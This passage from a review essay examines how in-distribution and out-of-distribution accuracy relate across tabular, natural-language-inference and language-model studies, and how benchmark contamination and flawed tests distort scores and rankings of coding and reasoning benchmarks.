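The two shifts dominated by changed inputs have the highest R². Liu and colleagues created the last one by resampling Californians by age, because changed inputs rarely dominated the natural shifts. Of the 169 pairs of places or years in these settings, they examined those where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The changed relation accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although they give the figure as 80% in their introduction.

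In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides, Namkoong, one of the researchers, concludes that the two accuracies are correlated only when changed inputs dominate. That is too strong. The taxi shift has the largest share from a changed relation, yet its R² of 0.511 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A changed relation can even leave a perfect line. If 10% of the labels in a two-class task flip at random, a model with accuracy a ends up with

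0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

The changed relation then causes the whole drop, but every model stays on the same line. Changed inputs can also move models off a shared line, as the different stains probably did in the tumour data.

ID and OOD accuracy stop following a linear trend when a shift affects models of similar ID accuracy differently. In the income task, predicting "no" for everyone gives 58.9% accuracy in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico. A badly tuned model that predicts "no" too often can therefore be less accurate than a good model in California but more accurate in Puerto Rico. This may explain some of the scatter, since the plots include badly tuned configurations.

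The ranking of the methods also varied from shift to shift. Tree-based methods were competitive on six of the seven shifts but lost about as much accuracy as the others. Choosing settings with labelled data from the new place substantially improved both tree-based methods and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. The 2025 version of the work, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), extended it to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing settings mattered more than which worst cases DRO considered.

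### The upward trend in TableShift

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks from areas such as finance, education and health. They chose only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models had a statistically significant gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The size of the gap varied widely across tasks.

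| Prediction | What changes | Drop for a tuned tree model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 points |
| Whether someone repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 points |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 points |
| Whether someone has diabetes | Race | 4.5 points |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 points |

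Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat ordinary tree-based models such as XGBoost. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps between ID and OOD accuracy, but only because their average ID accuracy was lower.

The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was larger where the label frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. Methods designed for changed label frequencies didn't eliminate the gap, and often lowered both accuracies.

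Gardner and colleagues also report that ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explain over 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. This is surprisingly high, given that a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the gaps unexplained. One possible reason is that the regression was fitted without an intercept. Software often computes R² for such regressions by measuring variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes R² higher. If OOD accuracies were around 75%, predictions that were typically wrong by 6 points would then have an R² of about 0.99.

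### Why both studies can be right

Gardner and colleagues pooled different tasks to compute their correlation, whereas Liu and colleagues computed R² separately for each shift. Pooling hid the falling trends within the tumour networks. It can even turn falling trends into a rising one, as two invented tasks show.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, ID accuracy | 70% | 71% | 72% |
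| Hard task, OOD accuracy | 66% | 65% | 64% |
| Easy task, ID accuracy | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Easy task, OOD accuracy | 86% | 85% | 84% |

The correlation is −1 within each task but 0.99 over all six points, because models do better on the easy task both ID and OOD. A pooled correlation of 0.81 is therefore little help in choosing a model for one task. OOD performance may well rise with ID performance within the individual TableShift tasks too, but we can't tell from the pooled figure.

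The studies also used different models and shifts. Gardner and colleagues kept the best configuration of each method by ID validation accuracy, while Liu and colleagues plotted every configuration. Both used census data on income, but accuracy fell 1.3 points between regions in TableShift and 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues chose the latter pair to show a strongly changed relation.

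Finally, changed label frequencies and a changed relation can be two descriptions of the same shift. In a pure label shift, P(x|y) stays the same, but by Bayes' rule

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

so the relation P(y|x) generally changes with P(y). Take a kind of record that is twice as common among high earners as among low earners. With California's label frequencies, someone with such a record has a 58% chance of earning more than $50,000. With Puerto Rico's, the chance is 19%. Liu and colleagues' method would count this as a changed relation, while Gardner and colleagues would measure a change in label frequencies.

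### Do causal features transfer better?

If the relation between features and outcome is unstable, one might keep only features that cause the outcome. In theory, a predictor that uses all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the features can change arbitrarily but the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used earlier research and expert advice to sort each task's features by causal role. For diabetes, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal. A broader "arguably causal" group also included features that may be both causes and effects, such as obesity and exercise. They classed high blood pressure and cholesterol as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

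The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. On all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature had the best ID and OOD accuracy, within statistical error, and the broader causal group did at least as well as the narrow one. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Models with only causal features also lost at least as much accuracy under the shift as models with every feature, except when predicting deaths in hospital, where they lost less because they always predicted the most common label.

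Adding anti-causal features improved OOD accuracy on all five tasks that had them. For example, blood pressure could help predict diabetes in both groups of patients if diabetes raises it in much the same way in each. Causal training methods such as IRM never beat ordinary models that used the broader set of causal features.

One objection is that the causal sets were too small. The narrow group had four of the 25 features for diabetes and five of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, so these models had much less information. The theory also requires every direct cause to be in the data, which is unlikely in a survey or hospital record. Using the broader group partly addresses this objection, but that group also lacks any causes that weren't recorded.

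*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt included causal features without checking whether each feature's relation to the outcome was stable. Several of these relations were unstable, while some non-causal features had stable ones. On this view, the experiments show that the theory's assumptions failed, not that causal predictors transfer badly when those assumptions hold.

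Nastl and Hardt largely agree with this objection. They say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for such tables. But the objection doesn't help a developer much, because checking stability requires labelled data from several places, and anyone with such data could select stable features whether or not they are causal.

Mistakes in sorting individual features don't seem to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models for checks such as removing one causal feature at a time and testing 500 random subsets of features per task. The only exceptions were in the task about students' answers, where some subsets beat the full set. Every random subset that did so lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

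The simplest explanation for why using all features works well is that the best predictor in one place is also the best in another when only the mix of inputs differs. This fits the small regional drop in TableShift's income task but not the move from California to Puerto Rico, where even a good model of how inputs relate to outcomes in California would make many mistakes.

### Newer models for tables

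Most of the models in these studies learn each table from scratch. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. Users typically give it the labelled training rows and the new, unlabelled rows, and it predicts their labels without changing its weights.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including several versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on three TableShift tasks. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. They report that AUROC dropped by 0.003 to 0.060 out of distribution, and conclude that these models have no inherent robustness to distribution shift.

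These drops in AUROC aren't comparable to the much larger drop in accuracy, 22.6 points, that tree models had on the home-equity loans, one of the three tasks. If only the label frequencies change, accuracy can fall a lot while AUROC stays the same. The study therefore doesn't show that foundation models solve the problem that Gardner and colleagues found.

Loza and colleagues also say that the upward trend between ID and OOD performance extends to foundation models, but they did not calculate a correlation. On the loan task, the ID scores were all between 0.70 and 0.74, and the two TabICL models had the best OOD scores but only moderate ID scores. The ID test set has only 278 rows, so small differences may be due to chance. Their comparison of pretraining data is also doubtful because they class TabFM as pretrained on real data but describe its training data as synthetic.

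Changes over time remain difficult for other neural networks too. Cai and Ye's *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* finds that deep tabular models often perform worse when trends and periodic patterns change the data. It identifies how developers split the data into training and validation sets as a key problem.

Because the size of the drop is hard to predict, another approach is to detect when a shift is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this with recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets, including census income and tumour images converted into tables of features. The changes in accuracy ranged from harmless to catastrophic, so an alarm for every unfamiliar table would often be unnecessary. The study therefore compares detectors by how many harmful shifts they catch at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

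## Language models: text inference, training loss and rebuilt tests

A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. People mostly prompt these models without training them for a specific task, so the models, like zero-shot CLIP, have no ID accuracy in the strict sense. Researchers use substitutes, such as a model's loss on held-out text similar to its pretraining data, or its score on a well-known public test.

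A public test can be OOD for one model and nearly ID for another, depending on the text each was trained on. It can also be contaminated, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes as test items, or other information about the test, leaking into training and inflating the score. A contaminated test no longer measures performance on new examples from any distribution.

### Contamination with and without copying

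*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned with and without test data. A version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six tests. Another, fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests, averaged 53.3%. A third, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so the much larger clean dataset raised the average more than training on the tests did.

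Training data can also contain a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The definition is broad, since a more general version of a problem also counts. MBPP also has questions as simple as flattening a nested list, which a large collection of code can be expected to cover. But the filters developers normally use to remove test questions caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

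Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and scoring it on both halves.

| Test and kind of duplicate | Gain on duplicated half | Gain on other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact or semantic | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP, exact | 17 points | 9 points |
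| MBPP, semantic | 2 points | 7 points |

Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, so Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". In other words, training on half of a test made the other half ID. The comparison with related tests is weak in places. On the test related to MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above guessing, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

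Accuracy on unduplicated MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when the training data contained far fewer semantic duplicates, at 4 per 10,000 examples, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data. However, they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data and had to write their own, so we can't use the experiment to determine how much contamination has inflated any published MuSR score.

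### One fine-tuned model, seven OOD tests

Fine-tuning gives a clearer ID test, though the pretraining data may still contain the OOD tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar". They fine-tuned two model families, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024), on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on that dataset and seven others. They kept only pairs with a yes-or-no answer, so guessing scores 50%.

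The table gives the average accuracy of the largest models over three runs, after training on 128 examples from SNLI.

| Test | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General sentence pairs | 70.7% | 70.9% |
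| HANS | Pairs on which simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases and near-paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT would seem to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but to have learned nothing useful if tested only on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test. The two models' in-distribution scores are within two points of each other, but OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS.

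Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether progress on one OOD test comes with progress on another. A plain correlation would be misleading, because fine-tuning raises ID accuracy and this tends to raise all the OOD scores. They therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part of OOD performance that ID performance predicts. They scored each model at many checkpoints (copies saved during fine-tuning) and, for each OOD test d, fitted a curve f_d that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint t is

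e_d(t) = OOD accuracy(t) − f_d(ID accuracy(t))

and the partial correlation of two tests is the Pearson correlation of their residuals. The residual is much like effective robustness, with the model's own checkpoints as the baseline. An invented run with four checkpoints shows how much this can change the result.

| ID accuracy | Test A | Predicted for A | Test B | Predicted for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
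| 60% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 70% | 53% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| 80% | 58% | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 67% | 65% | 78% | 80% |

The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.87, but their partial correlation, controlling for ID accuracy, is −1. Whenever the model does better on A than its ID accuracy predicts, it does worse on B than predicted.

In the real runs, the partial correlations followed no clear pattern. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models weren't more consistent than smaller ones.

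Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. OPT 30B scored close to chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so changes in its scores on those tests may mean very little. Neighbouring checkpoints are also similar, so strong correlations are more likely to appear by chance. But OLMo2 32B scored above 60% on all seven OOD tests, and the OLMo2 models showed no clear pattern either.

The study covers a single task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. It also compares checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't measure how well one OOD test predicts another across varied models.

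### Pretraining data and the loss curve

Results are much more regular for loss during pretraining. A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to measure how a model's losses on different datasets are related. For test questions, it used the loss on the correct answer.

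If L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two datasets, the checkpoints of one training set-up lie close to a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model with this pretraining data could reach on the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting E_y and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ, so the relationship is similar to accuracy on the line. For example, if E_x = 2, E_y = 3, K = 1 and κ = 0.5, L_y falls from 4 to 3.5 as L_x falls from 3 to 2.25.

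Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time to see what would shift the curve. Model size, the length of text a model processes at once, and the optimisation settings they compared had almost no effect. Architecture had little effect, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve a lot, as it did for CLIP. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion words and word fragments.

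| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

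Switching architecture changed the loss on test questions by at most 0.16, while switching pretraining data changed it by up to 0.87. Models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the questions than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Loss on general text is therefore useful for tracking progress within one training run but is a poor basis for choosing pretraining data. More than half of the gap on the questions between the Pile and FineWeb-Edu comes from MMLU, one of the five tests, which has exam questions on many subjects.

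Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubt that another architecture or a larger model would change the curves much. That goes further than their evidence, since the models they trained themselves were small by current standards. They also studied only ordinary pretraining, and developers now train models extensively after that stage.

A predictable loss doesn't guarantee predictable accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, though its loss still followed the power law.

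### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls as a model assigns higher probability to the data. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness, so the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case with two possible answers, where a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its log-perplexity is

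−a · log(c) − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A model with 70% accuracy and 95% confidence has a worse log-perplexity of 0.93, because each confident mistake adds so much to it. At 95% confidence, a model needs about 79% accuracy to match the first model's log-perplexity.

To test this in practice, they trained a small transformer to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 digits, tested OOD performance on strings of 128, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Across these checkpoints, accuracy and log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 on new short strings, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy. On the long strings the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy was one of the most confident and had one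 of the worst OOD perplexities.

Averaging can also hide mistakes. If a model copying 10,000 digits gives one correct digit a probability of only 0.1%, the copy is wrong, but the mistake adds just 0.0007 to the log-perplexity. Veličković and colleagues prove that a broad class of transformers cannot avoid such errors. If such a model can confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string, then for each sufficiently long prefix there is a nearly identical string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

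Counting ones is an artificial task, and transformers are known to have trouble extending it to longer strings. Perplexity may track accuracy much better under milder shifts in ordinary text. Still, anyone who chooses a checkpoint by its OOD loss should also check accuracy if labels are available.

### Do OOD tests reveal shortcuts?

People often use OOD tests to find out whether a model relies on spurious features, which language researchers also call shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well the tests work for this purpose. They studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained others themselves.

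One known shortcut is to choose an answer that is near words from the question. To measure reliance on it, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and computed the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They did this for five shortcuts, ranked the models by reliance, and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each OOD test.

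They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that two rankings put 85% of pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.09 means about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The last column shows how strongly a model relied on shortcuts when trained on the dataset instead.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Drop from shortcuts after training on it |
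|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five OOD tests were much worse than the ordinary ID test at identifying models that avoid shortcuts. One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, the problem Salaudeen and colleagues describe for image benchmarks. This can't fully explain the result, because training on TriviaQA strongly encourages shortcuts, yet it is the best test for them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more.

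Even with good agreement over the whole ranking, the top-ranked model could be a poor choice. The best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

This comparison favors the ID test because Štefánik and colleagues measured shortcuts on SQuAD's held-out questions. A model that does well on the questions without a shortcut therefore gets both a higher ID score and a smaller drop. The study also covers only known shortcuts, and NaturalQuestions may reveal other weaknesses that nobody has listed yet.

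### A rebuilt arithmetic test

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), inspired by the ImageNet replication. They hired people to write 1,205 problems like those in GSM8k, a popular test of school arithmetic, and called the new set GSM1k. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. Other people, shown four old problems and a new one, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new set was apparently no harder.

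Some models of that time, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The strongest models' scores fell little or not at all. Models that gave GSM8k's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. The best models were already scoring over 95% on GSM8k by then, so neither test would stay useful for comparing them for long.

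A rebuilt test mainly detects memorised questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some MuSR questions raised accuracy on the rest of MuSR as much as on the duplicated questions. Accuracy would therefore not have dropped on a faithful new version of MuSR, even though the gain didn't carry over to a related test. ImageNetV2 had a similar limitation because it followed ImageNet's labelling procedure.

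*Test of Time* (2025) describes two other common checks. Researchers reword existing questions, or compare a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Neither check is perfect, since rewording may make a question less clear and newer questions may be harder.

### Public and fresh coding tests

Most of the recent comparisons involve programming. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs from open-source projects, and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision and reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for some of the bugs.

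OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026), OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that roughly 30% of 731 public tasks were broken.

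Epoch AI describes the DeepSWE benchmark as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects involved, which limits contamination. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that leading models were within 30 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that contamination had inflated some weaker models' scores on SWE-bench Pro. But nobody matched the two benchmarks for difficulty, and a weak model can score zero on a harder test even if it never saw the easier one in training.

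By November, DeepSWE had itself become the familiar test in a new comparison. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, takes 89 of its tasks and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two current models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The paper presents the drops as a sign of overfitting, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder. Unlike GSM1k, it had no comparison group of people or uncontaminated models to rule this out.

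The evidence that Kimi had learned about a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is more direct. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The task doesn't give the ranges, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four when asked for its instructions. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

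### Whether rankings hold

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write the next questions in the test and their correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8k.

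The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 tests, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last is strong evidence that its original score is unreliable, but it doesn't establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. A model can reproduce a question it could also have answered unaided. If ERNIE deserved about 70% of the credit it lost, it would still come first, even if the other three kept their full original scores. On the other hand, the matching rule was strict, so some leaked questions probably went unnoticed. A fresh version of the 20 tests would settle the ranking better than any correction to the old scores.

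Better scoring can also change rankings. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but added stricter tests to half of them. These tests rejected about a fifth of the 11,041 fixes examined. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The former leader fell to fifth, and the agent that had been third fell to eighth.

Agents near the top are so close together that almost any disturbance reorders them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. Suppose an agent has passed 400 of the 500 tasks and each pass has a one-in-six chance of deletion. Chance variation in the number of deletions typically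 moves its score by about 1.5 points, which can be more than its lead over the next agent.
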